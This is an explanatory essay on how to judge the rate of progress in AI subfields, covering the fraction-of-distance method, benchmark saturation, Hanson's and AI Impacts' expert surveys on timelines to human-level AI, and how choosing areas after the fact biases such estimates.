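# Uneven progress across the subfields of AI, and how to judge the rate of progress in a field as it was once defined

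## What does it mean to say how far a part of AI has come?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as understanding speech or proving theorems. Researchers have long divided it into parts, which have not all advanced at the same speed. How fast AI has advanced therefore depends on which parts one looks at and how one defines them.

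Chatbots and image generators are real successes. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Someone in 2026 might offer both technologies as proof that AI has come a long way in thirty-odd years, but two lists of the parts of AI from 1992 include neither. The first is the set of session headings from the national conference that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in San Jose that July. The headings, catalogued in dblp's *10th AAAI 1992*, run from tutoring and learning through natural language, perception and planning to robot navigation. The second is from a month later, when Skalsky (1992), in *AAAI-93 Call for Papers*, gave authors 58 content areas to choose from for the next year's meeting.

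The session headings alone would be weak evidence, because reviewers accepted only 133 of the 636 papers submitted (Rosenbloom and Szolovits, 1992). The call for papers is better evidence, because AAAI used it to invite papers on "all aspects of AI", though it also let authors add their own areas. The European conference that year was similar. Judging by the titles in the *List of contents of the Proceedings of the 10'th European Conference* (1992), the closest paper to a chatbot was a two-page one on information-seeking dialogues, and the closest to an image generator was one on automating graphics design.

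The ideas of AI art and conversational programs already existed in the early 1990s. The programme of AAAI's *Tenth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1992) mentions an exhibition of AI art in San Jose, with still images among its four pieces. The *List of contents of the Proceedings of the 12'th AAAI National Conference* records a 1994 paper by M. L. Mauldin on "ChatterBots". It concerned programs that compete for the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the program from the person. But there was no body of researchers who called either one their field. That has since changed, and AAAI's list of more than 200 topics for its 2027 conference includes "Conversational AI & Dialog Systems" and "Image & Video Synthesis".

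### Subfields

A subfield is a part of AI research with its own problems, methods and meetings. Six from the 1992 call for papers give an idea of the range:

- machine translation, which turns text in one human language into another;
- speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into written words;
- vision, which works out from camera images what objects are present and where;
- theorem proving, which derives mathematical proofs by computer;
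- robot navigation, which gets a mobile machine from one place to another without collisions;
- computer-aided education, which includes programs that tutor a student.

Machine translation is an example of a subfield with "its own problems and methods". Yorick Wilks of New Mexico State University gave an invited talk on it at the San Jose conference. According to the AAAI programme, researchers disagreed about whether to translate with hand-written symbolic rules or with statistics, which a team at IBM had recently used with some success. Wilks favoured rules, and he hoped that tests might settle the question fairly soon in translation, unlike in AI more generally. A specialist in robot navigation had no stake in this dispute and no special expertise to judge it.

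When parts of a field grow apart, they often start holding separate meetings. The economist Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 1991 he presented a paper on probability at the main international AI conference. A questioner asked how it could be AI, since it used mathematics. Hanson recalls in his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate* that the probability specialists started their own conference to have a place to publish. By 1992, Rosenbloom and Szolovits were describing "growing gaps between maturing subdisciplines" and looking for papers that would bridge them.

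Subfields also vary greatly in size, and some contain others. In the 1991 version of the official classification of computing kept by the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, natural language processing is one of eleven named areas within AI, alongside robotics, vision and learning (ACM 1991). It has seven topics of its own, including machine translation, speech recognition and synthesis, and discourse. So "language has come far" could be true of speech recognition and false of discourse, and two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the claim.

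One of those seven topics was "language models", which is also the name of the technology behind today's chatbots. A topic can keep its name while its subject changes beyond recognition. What counts as AI also changes. In 1991 ACM classified computer graphics and image processing separately from AI, so a program that made pictures would not obviously have counted as AI progress.

### Level, rate and change of rate

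People who argue about progress often confuse three questions: how capable systems are now (the level), how fast they got there (the rate), and whether that rate is changing. Finding the level takes one measurement, and finding the rate takes two, at known dates. Detecting a change in the rate takes at least three, because one has to compare the gain in an earlier period with the gain in a later one.

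Here are invented scores for two imaginary subfields, Alpha and Beta. A score of 0 means no ability, and 100 means human level, which is about how well a competent person does the tasks that the subfield studies.

| | 1992 | 2002 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Beta | 2 | 4 | 12 |

In 2012 Alpha was far more able than Beta, scoring 70 against Beta's 12. Yet both gained 10 points over the twenty years, so on this scale they progressed at the same average rate. Alpha's progress was steady at 5 points per decade, while Beta's accelerated from 2 points in the first decade to 8 in the second.

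Chatbots in 2026 are good evidence that machines have reached a high level of ability. Judging the rate of progress also requires a measurement from the base year, the earlier year we count from. That measurement is hard to get for chatbots, because in 1992 there was no subfield whose members had said what a good chatbot should be able to do.

### The fraction of the distance

Subfields work on such different things that their raw scores do not compare. A percentage of words correctly recognised and a number of objects successfully grasped have no common unit. One way round this is to measure each subfield against its own goal. AI Impacts, in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, reproduces a survey question that does so. (HLAI is short for human-level AI, and AI Impacts is a research group that studies AI forecasts.) The question has the researcher consider three points:

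- A, where the area was when the researcher began working in it;
- B, where it is now;
- C, where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area".

The fraction of the distance is the share of the gap between A and C that lies behind the field at B:

f = (B − A) / (C − A)

For Alpha in the table, this is 10 points out of 40, or 25%. For Beta, it is 10 out of 98, or about 10%. The two subfields progressed at the same rate in points, but Alpha's rate is higher on this scale because it had less far to go. Both answers are correct, so any claim about speed has to specify the scale.

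In a survey, researchers judge by feel where A, B and C lie instead of calculating the fraction from scores. C is especially ambiguous, because "a competent person" could be a professional translator or someone who has taken two years of evening classes. Human level is also a low standard for some tasks. People are poor at handling thousands of constraints in a timetable, so a program may have surpassed them long ago, and the fraction can't measure progress beyond that point. Reaching human level in one subfield is also a much smaller achievement than human-level AI, which would match people in every area.

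From the fraction one can get a forecast by linear extrapolation, which means assuming that each future year closes as much of the gap as the average past year did. If a field covered the fraction f in n years, the whole distance takes n/f years, and n of those have already gone by. What remains is

n/f − n years.

Take a field that covered 10% of the distance in 20 years. The whole distance takes 20/0.10 = 200 years, so 180 years remain. The result is very sensitive to f when f is small:

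| Fraction covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 |
| 5% | 380 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 50% | 20 |

An expert who wavers between 5% and 10% probably does not feel very unsure, but the difference changes the forecast by two centuries. Hanson, whose own guess for the twenty years to 2012 was 5–10%, drew the loose conclusion that at current rates there is at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries.

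The extrapolated date depends heavily on the assumption that progress continues "at current rates". For Beta, the formula gives 176 years from 2012, or 2188. But Beta's gain quadrupled from one decade to the next. If the gain kept quadrupling each decade, the next two gains would be 32 and 128 points, and Beta would pass human level before 2032. The three measurements are not enough to determine which continuation is right. AI Impacts states that the constant rate is an assumption, and notes that if progress is accelerating and continues to do so, the extrapolated dates are too late. This is why its survey asked about acceleration separately.

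### Benchmarks and saturation

The two sources for A and B are expert judgement and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks are especially useful for measuring a rate of progress because the tasks stay the same. If a 2015 system and a 2025 system took the same test, the difference between their scores does not depend on anybody's memory.

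But benchmarks become saturated when the best systems score so high that the benchmarks no longer separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth highest scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, which gives a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty and close to 0 when it is large.

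On a test of 10,000 questions, the best system might score 92% and the fifth-best 90%. Their default settings give this test an uncertainty of about 4 points, so R is about 0.5 and the index about 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth-best system scored 80% instead, the index would fall to about 0.002, and the test would still distinguish between the top systems.

They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems score about the same but well below the ceiling. If the top scores are all near 40%, the systems may just be stuck on the same problem, and a new method can spread the scores out again. They also distinguish saturation from human-level performance. Systems can pass the human score on a test and still differ measurably from one another, so the test remains useful. Many tests have no trustworthy human score, because nobody measured one or different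 teams measured it differently.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks for language models and found nearly half of them saturated, with older ones more often so. This makes progress over decades hard to measure, because a saturated test cannot register further improvement, and scores that stay flat near the maximum are weak evidence that the field has slowed. The oldest benchmark in their set was also only 114 months old, or under ten years, partly because they chose tests in current use. The tests by which developers judge language models today therefore cannot supply a twenty-year rate.

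### Why anyone wants the rate

The most ambitious reason to measure progress in AI's subfields is forecasting. Hanson and AI Impacts both wanted to use how fast the subfields are approaching human level to try to estimate when AI as a whole will get there. More modestly, a funding agency choosing between speech and robotics would like to know which has been advancing, though a field that has moved slowly for twenty years may be either a poor investment or a neglected one. A rate of progress for some reasonable set of subfields would also help test public claims that AI is booming or has stalled. Someone who believes in the boom can cite chatbots, and a sceptic can as easily cite whatever has disappointed, so examples alone don't show who is right.

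The areas of AI that come to mind today are not a fair sample of those that existed at the start, because people remember, rename and talk about the ones that did well. Hanson ran into this problem while informally surveying AI researchers, and in October 2013 he made it a rule to ask about progress in a field "as it was conceived twenty years ago".

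## What have researchers said about progress in their own subfields?

Hanson's survey grew out of the 2012 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which the probability specialists had founded. He presented a paper there that summer, and the other talks made him think about how far the field had come in 21 years. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges found 26.7% of the sentences true, and thought that 7.9% described an event that stood out in the video. Hanson considered this a good result for such a hard problem. Commercial chatbots now routinely describe videos.

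He asked himself "how far have we come in last twenty years", compared with "how far we have to go to reach human level abilities". For probability and related areas he guessed 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few people at UAI who had also spent twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over thirty years he thought progress had even slowed, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning, near the start of that period, had been such a big step.

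Hanson suspected that 5–10% was typical, but he wanted estimates from senior people in other areas. Until September 2017 he kept asking experts he met and adding their replies to his blog post. In the table, a dash means he recorded no answer about acceleration.

| Recorded | Person and occasion | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2012 | Hanson and a few others, UAI | Probability-related areas | 5–10% | None noticeable |
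| Oct 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, Singularity Summit | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| Dec 2012 | Murray Shanahan, Artificial General Intelligence conference | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| Oct 2013 | Wendy Hall, workshop of the US National Science Foundation | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| Oct 2013 | Claire Cardie, same workshop | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
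| Oct 2013 | Boi Faltings, same workshop | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | – |
| May 2014 | Aaron Dollar, private event | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Aug 2014 | Peter Norvig, after a talk by Hanson | Language, search and constraints | No figure | – |
| Sep 2014 | Timothy Meese, closed workshop | Early visual processing in humans | About 5% | Slower |
| Jan 2015 | Francesca Rossi, closed meeting | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
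| Jan 2015 | Margaret Boden, closed meeting | None in particular | 5% | – |
| Jul 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 2–3 years |
| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | – |
| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Jul 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, but only in the last five years |
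| Sep 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

Thirteen of these entries give a percentage, and the median is 5%, so Hanson's guess held up fairly well among the people he happened to meet. But the entries vary enormously. Faltings and Kautz said that programs could already match people in the 1990s at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values for many variables that together obey a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Hall, Dollar and Husfeldt put their subfields at less than 1% of the way there. An average of these answers would describe hardly any subfield.

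Experts on closely related subjects also disagreed. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said 10% with the pace slowing, while Faltings and Kautz considered constraint satisfaction finished by human standards. They may have had different tasks in mind. A program can be superb at solving a timetable once somebody has written down the rules, and still be poor at working out what the rules should be. In language, Cardie said 20% and Kautz, three years later, said 10%. Linear extrapolation turns that difference into 80 years remaining against 180. (Cardie gave her answer nine years before ChatGPT came out.)

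In his reply, Norvig described uneven progress within language, which makes a single number for it awkward. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. He thought machines had far surpassed people at finding all the pages relevant to a search and did pretty well at leaving out irrelevant ones.

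### The clarification of October 2013

On the day he recorded the answers of Hall, Cardie and Faltings, Hanson added the rule about judging fields as people conceived them twenty years ago. He explained, "Looking backward one can define areas in which we've made great progress." A survey that lets people define their area today will tend to pick up areas defined around a success, and he wanted to avoid that selection effect.

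The survey follows the rule only loosely. Hanson had been collecting answers for fourteen months by then, and he did not say that he went back to the earlier respondents. He also did not record how he phrased the question to each person afterwards. Kelley's subfield in 2015 was "big data analysis", a name few people would have used in 1995. Meese studies vision in humans, so his answer is about how well scientists understand the human visual system, not how well machines see.

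The survey has other problems too. Hanson asked whoever he met, in conversation, and had already published his own answer. He also needed people with twenty years in a subfield, so he could not hear from subfields that researchers had abandoned sooner. That probably makes the results too optimistic, if anything. The survey is best read as about fifteen informed opinions from an unusually wide range of subfields, including several that larger surveys missed.

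### How the answers turned into centuries

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that at past rates it would take two to four centuries for half of the subfields to reach human level. At a constant rate, a field that covers 10% of the distance in twenty years takes two centuries to cover all of it, and one that covers 5% takes four.

AI Impacts extrapolated the individual answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces exactly this number. At 5% per 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020.

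These dates assume a constant rate of progress, so it matters how many respondents saw acceleration. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) still mentions only one, in the slowest-moving subfield. That was accurate in December 2014, when Dollar was the only one, but Hanson kept adding answers. Of the nine entries that now include an answer on the subject in the table further down the page, four report acceleration (Dollar, Kelley, Kautz for language, and Legault). Three of the four also dated the change, to between about 2011 and 2013.

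### The puzzle of 2015

Other surveys had asked AI researchers directly when human-level AI would arrive, and they typically said in thirty or forty years. How could that be, if most subfields had covered 5 or 10% of the distance in twenty years and were hardly accelerating? Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, offered nine possible explanations. (Katja Grace leads AI Impacts.) In brief:

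- Hardly anyone had answered the question about past progress, and Hanson may have hit on slow subfields or people who are hard to impress.
- People may have tended to agree with Hanson, or to be modest in front of him.
- People are too optimistic when they think about their own project from the inside. Asking about past progress makes them take the outside view, which means judging by how similar efforts have gone.
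- Different people may be willing to answer the two questions.
- Estimating the fraction of the distance may be hopeless, so that the answers mean nothing.
- Estimating the date may be hopeless, with the same result.
- People may use one scale for distance and another for acceleration.
- Researchers may expect a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI without help from the rest.
- Researchers may have reasons to expect acceleration that do not show in their answers about the past.

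To illustrate the explanation about scales, suppose a researcher thinks her field is 5% of the way to human level and that this share doubles every ten years. She might well say that there is no acceleration, since the doubling time is steady. Yet the share would reach 80% after forty years and 100% after about 43, which is close to the direct forecasts. Someone who hears "5% in twenty years, no acceleration" and extrapolates in a straight line gets 380 years for the remaining 95%. If researchers think this way, the two sets of answers do not conflict.

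Grace did not choose among the nine. She suggested asking a larger group Hanson's kind of question, to see whether the difference came from the question or from his small, casual sample.

### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts and its collaborators did this the following year. They wrote to all 1,634 authors they could reach from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the part of AI in which programs learn from data. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 responded, or 21%. Each person received a random selection of the questions, and 111 answered the ones about past progress.

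AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the questions and credits the approach to Hanson. Respondents named the AI research area in which they had worked longest, then said how many years they had worked in it. They next answered the three-point question (A, B and C) by giving the fraction of the distance as a percentage. Finally, they divided their time in the area into two halves and said which half had seen faster progress, or whether the two were about the same.

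This question differs from Hanson's in two ways. It covers the respondent's own career, however short, whereas Hanson always asked about twenty years. Respondents also labelled their area as they saw it in 2016, and were not told to think back to how people defined it at the start of the period.

AI Impacts extrapolated each answer in a straight line and took medians:

| Group | People | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
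|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
| – at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 |
| – at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 |
| – under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |
| – broad label, such as "machine learning" | 69 as printed | 32 |
| – narrow label, such as "robotics" | 70 | 44 |

The counts for broad and narrow labels can't both be right, because they add up to 139 people and there were only 107. The split by experience does add up, with groups of 38 and 69. Since 69 appears in both splits, someone may have copied it from one to the other, though this is a guess. If so, the broad group would have 37 people. AI Impacts also mentions 42 subfields, but its "complete list" has 25 entries, or 24 once the duplicate entry for image processing is removed, so perhaps somebody swapped the digits. These discrepancies don't affect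 the overall median of 36 years, but they make the comparison of broad with narrow labels less reliable than the rest.

The result was surprising given the puzzle of 2015. When AI Impacts asked people directly for the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 2056. The extrapolation from past progress also gives 2056, so taking the outside view does not by itself produce long forecasts. Grace's suggestion that different people answer the two questions cannot explain much either, because AI Impacts drew both sets of answers from the same pool.

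The agreement does not prove that 2056 was a sound estimate. Other respondents forecast when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same as every task. The combined forecast of Grace and her co-authors gave an even chance of that within 122 years, compared with 45 years for tasks. Such a large difference between similar questions lends some support to Grace's explanation that predicting when human-level AI will arrive is hopelessly difficult.

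### Why Hanson's answers imply ten times as long

Hanson himself suggested that experience explains the difference between his respondents' answers and those in the 2016 survey. In February 2020 he told AI Impacts that he had only asked people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested filtering the 2016 answers in the same way. The median rose from 36 years to 142. So experience, or something that goes with it, accounts for a factor of about four, and a factor of 2.6 remains between those veterans and Hanson's respondents. But there were only eight veterans, one of whom gave an answer that implies more than a thousand years, and replacing a couple of them could have moved the median by decades.

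AI Impacts suggested two reasons why experience might matter. Most of the progress may have come recently, so that newcomers saw a faster average rate than veterans, or newcomers may overrate what they have seen. Hanson favours something like the second explanation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that people who consider AI in the abstract rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. Someone who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years, in his view, knows which ones remain unsolved, and can list the simplifications that made the problem manageable for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go. He still put human-level AI at least a century away, but he added that past experience stops being relevant if the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives change.

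The veterans' longer forecasts may simply result from the formula for the years remaining, n/f − n. If people tend to give a similar percentage no matter how long they have worked, those with longer careers will get longer forecasts. The medians largely fit this pattern. Respondents had a median career of six years. Someone with six years in an area would have to answer 13% to produce the overall median of 36 years from 2020 (6/0.13 is about 46 years, minus the six already worked and the four from 2016 to 2020). Someone with exactly twenty years would have to answer 12% to produce the veterans' median of 142.

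These two imaginary people could both be right about the same field only if it had slipped back a little between 1996 and 2010. Otherwise, it could not have closed 12% of its gap since 1996 and also 13% of the gap that was left in 2010. Acceleration alone would therefore have to be extreme to explain the difference. This is a reconstruction from medians, and the real people worked in different areas for different lengths of time, but it suggests that at least part of the effect of experience comes from arithmetic.

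The direct forecasts fit this suspicion. Seniority had no detectable effect on them in 2016 (p = 0.47 in the regression by Grace and her co-authors). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that time in the field again made no significant difference in the 2023 survey. If long experience made people more sober about AI in general, one would expect their forecasts to show it. Hanson could reply that veterans are as careless as anyone about abstract questions, and that only a concrete question gets them to use what they know. A better test would be to ask the same veterans about both the last six years and the last twenty.

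The 2016 survey sampled researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML. They worked on machine learning, which was one area of AI among many in 1992 and has since done best. A researcher who had spent twenty years on computer-assisted training or knowledge representation had little reason to publish there. Analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, where Hanson got answers of 5% and 10%, do not appear in the 2016 answers. By choosing the leading conferences of 2015, AI Impacts unintentionally selected the approach that had been most successful by then.

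The size of the effect is unclear. In 2023, AI Impacts widened its sample to six publication venues, including two general AI conferences, and researchers from the added venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. But machine learning had probably taken over much of the general conferences by then, so the comparison can't show what a broad sample would have said in 2016.

More experienced researchers were also less likely to respond. Those who did not answer the 2016 invitation had been in the field for 11.1 years on average, compared with 8.6 for those who did. Grace and her co-authors call the differences between the groups small, which is fair for the direct forecasts, since these do not vary with seniority. But the extrapolations rise with experience, from 24 to 142 years, so the overall median of 36 is probably too low for the whole population of authors.

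Many respondents gave their area as "machine learning", "deep learning" or "deep neural networks". The last two refer to training networks with many layers of simple units, and "deep learning" became a common label only after 2006. A veteran could not have chosen it under Hanson's rule, because nobody in 1996 called their field that. Deep learning is also the name of a method, so it is hard to picture point C, which would be human-level abilities at the tasks studied in deep learning.

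People with broad labels implied 32 years, and those with narrow labels implied 44. AI Impacts remarks that one would expect the opposite, because machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do. Perhaps people think first of successes when they consider a broad field, and of failures when they consider a narrow one such as robotics. But the difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between the surveys, and the faulty counts make it even less reliable. The narrow labels also date from 2016, so this comparison cannot measure how much the answers would change if people had to use an old definition.

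AI Impacts was interested in the progress that remained, so it left out the four answers, out of 111, that were 100% or more, meaning the field had already reached human level. Counting them as zero years would move the median down by only two places in the ranking of the other 107. Leaving out such answers could matter more for the eight veterans, where one extra answer shifts the median noticeably. In Hanson's survey, the median is 372 to 374 years with or without the two entries that put constraint satisfaction past human level, because so many people said 5%.

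The exclusion is still odd in principle. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. That assumption is open to dispute, but if it holds, subfields that have already reached human level should count towards the median.

Hanson asked people face to face, while AI Impacts sent them a confidential online form. Politeness towards Hanson's known view may well explain part of the remaining factor of 2.6. Chance might explain it too, since one group had eight people and the other about fifteen.

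Experience explains the largest part of the gap, but partly for a reason unrelated to better judgment. The restriction to machine learning probably comes next, though its size is unknown. Neither survey is a proper test of progress against a field's original definition. Hanson rightly used that definition but asked too few people, and the larger AI Impacts survey did not use it.

### What people said about acceleration

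In 2016, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 10% said the first half. (A table in the appendix of the 2017 paper has 65% and 11%.) This doesn't necessarily contradict Hanson's early respondents, who saw no acceleration over twenty years. The 2016 respondents had a median career of six years, so the typical respondent was comparing 2013–2016 with 2010–2013. Kelley, Kautz and Legault also noticed a faster pace from around that time. The surveys agree fairly well that something changed in the early 2010s, at least in the areas they share.

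Two three-year periods provide little evidence about a long-term trend. Researchers with short careers may also have trouble judging progress in their early years, because new doctoral students are busy learning what is already known and may only later notice what is new. Neither Hanson nor AI Impacts asked people to allow for the growth of computing power when they judged the pace, which makes "steady" harder to interpret.

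### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked both questions again in 2022 and 2023. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 respondents, all authors from the same two conferences, and almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016. Other researchers ran a survey in 2019, but they reworded many questions, so AI Impacts considers much of that data not directly comparable. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the larger round of October 2023, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%.

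The results for past progress appeared in a journal in October 2025, in the final version of the 2023 paper. There Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, set the three rounds side by side:

| Progress in the respondent's area was faster in | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the second half of their time there | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| the first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |

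In every round, a clear majority of respondents reported acceleration. The paper interprets this as a sign that AI progress sped up over their careers, which is a reasonable but limited inference. The median time in the area was five years in 2023, so the typical respondent was comparing roughly 2021–2023 with 2018–2021. If the 2016 and 2023 answers are both right, the pace picked up in the early 2010s and again around 2021. Better memory of recent advances could also explain the majorities. That bias would produce much the same percentages in any year, so the drop in the majority since 2016 counts slightly against this explanation.

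The fraction question gave a median of 19 years to human level in the respondent's own area, or about 2042. In the same survey, the direct forecast was 24 years for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 93 years for every occupation. The extrapolated date was fourteen years earlier than in 2016, though it should not have moved if the rate of progress was constant, the definitions were stable and the respondents were similar. By the same calculation as before, a respondent with five years in an area has to answer about 21% to arrive at 19 years, compared with 13% for a respondent with six years in 2016. Either researchers saw faster progress, or they had come to think of human level as nearer, or the areas they named had changed. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

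AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has no figures for either question, so the October 2023 answers, now three years old, appear to be the latest.

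## How does choosing areas after the fact distort the rate of progress?

Hanson wanted people to judge fields by their old definitions because he worried that they would otherwise choose what to measure after seeing how things turned out.

Suppose that in some base year researchers divide AI into ten areas. Nobody knows yet which areas will do well. Twenty years later, they have covered the following fractions of the distance to human level:

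1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%.

The median is 5%, so by linear extrapolation the median area has 380 years left.

Now suppose someone has lost the old list and asks about whatever areas come to mind. These are the three that did best, with 10, 20 and 50%. They average 26.7%. At that rate, the whole distance takes 75 years, of which 55 remain. All three experts told the truth, but the forecast still fell from almost four centuries to 55 years, because whether an area made the list depended on how well it had done.

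Part of this drop comes from switching from a median to an average. The average of all ten areas is 10.9%, which leaves 163 years, and the median of the best three is 20%, which leaves 80. So selection alone shortens the forecast by a factor of about three when we compare averages, and almost five when we compare medians.

Nobody has to forget the slow areas completely for this to happen. Suppose people mention each area in proportion to its progress, so that the 50% area comes up fifty times as often as a 1% area. The average over all mentions is then

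m + s²/m,

where m is the plain average and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the areas differ. Here m is 10.9 and s is about 14.1, so the result is 29.2%, with about 49 years left. That is slightly worse than remembering only the best three. If all ten areas had moved at the same speed, s would be zero and the bias would disappear. The more uneven progress is, the more it matters who picks the areas and when.

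### How successes get onto the list

Choosing areas after the fact distorts the rate of progress partly because people name new areas once something has worked. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the topics of 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, "large language models" was the topic of 5 papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Machine translation, which was on the 1992 list, peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022, while the conference almost tripled in size. Asked to name their area in 2025, many people at ACL would have said large language models.

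An area that got its name because of a success is unlikely to have a disappointing record. As with chatbots, there is also no base-year measurement to compare against. Paper counts measure attention rather than progress, and some authors probably put the new label on work they would have done anyway, but that relabelling is itself a problem for a survey.

Khanbayov and Kurban tried to predict which topics would take off, using warning signs in the publication record that they tuned on papers from 2017 to 2021. When they tested the signs on 2023–2025, 27% of the topics they flagged took off, compared with 13.5% of topics in general. That is better than guessing, but nearly three quarters of the flagged topics did not take off. A list made in the base year will therefore contain many promising areas that did not take off, and a list made later will leave them out.

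People can also change what an area includes without changing its name. Imagine a subfield with four tasks that have gone 2, 4, 4 and 30% of the way in 20 years. The average is 10%, which leaves 180 years at the same rate. If people gradually start using the subfield's name for only the fourth task, the figure rises to 30%, which leaves 47 years. This change is harder to notice than a new name. Going by Norvig's reply to Hanson, progress in language would have looked much better under a definition that kept translation and speech recognition but dropped deeper question answering.

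The movement of researchers can also distort survey estimates of progress. Suppose the ten areas began with equal numbers of people, who have since moved around until each area's workforce is proportional to its progress. The best area now has 50 people, the next has 20, and so on down to one person in each of the two slowest, for a total of 109. If a survey reaches all of them, the median answer is 20%, although the median area has covered 5%. Using the median doesn't prevent this distortion, because it is taken over people and the slow areas have hardly any people left.

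Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, measured a milder kind of movement among 4,181 established language researchers. They published close to 80% of their papers at language conferences until 2020, but 63% by 2025. The share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. The share at broad AI conferences such as AAAI's fell from 19% to 7%.

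Jurgens attributes the shift more to changing habits about where to publish than to changing topics, so it isn't evidence that people left slow areas. It is still a problem for surveys that find their respondents through conferences, as AI Impacts did, because a person can enter or leave the sample by publishing elsewhere while doing the same work.

The study also included only researchers who had published on language since 2021, which removed 1,222 of 5,403 candidates, or 23%. That requirement makes sense for a study of where active researchers publish. But a survey of current authors would also miss these people, and some of them may have left because they were making no progress on their problems.

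Finally, some reports are written to advertise gains. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's apparent rank. They took thirteen methods for predicting things such as sales or electricity use and ranked them on thirteen datasets. Papers in this area typically report results on about four datasets, and there are 715 ways to pick four out of thirteen. With the right choice of four, 46% of the methods could be made to rank first, and 77% could be made to rank in the top three. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

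That experiment concerns what authors could do, and it is much harder to show that they do it. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reviews 28 studies of methods for choosing which columns of a dataset a program should use. The studies tested on between 2 and 19 datasets, and only four included a notably hard one from the US National Cancer Institute. One of those four reported only how long the program ran. There may have been good reasons for leaving the dataset out of the other 24 studies, but a reader cannot tell.

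### How successes drop off the list

Selection can also make progress look too slow, because people often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* made its usual slogan, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", famous as Tesler's theorem. In his *CV*, Larry Tesler corrects the quotation to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which he said in about 1970.

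Tesler was talking about people who define humanity by its unique intelligence, and who therefore have to deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligence. The misquotation is about which work counts as AI, so it is more relevant to measuring progress. If reading printed text stops being AI once it works, a list of AI's areas will contain only unsolved ones. In 2004, the historian Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern as an odd paradox in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the failures.

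The evidence for the AI effect is mostly remarks like these by people who know the field well. The effect may also be weaker than it used to be. When funding was scarce, researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation, but companies now have good reason to put it on their products.

In the example, suppose that people no longer count the 50% area as AI:

| Areas counted | Average | Years left | Median | Years left |
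|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10.9% | 163 | 5% | 380 |
| Best three only | 26.7% | 55 | 20% | 80 |
| All except the best | 6.6% | 285 | 5% | 380 |

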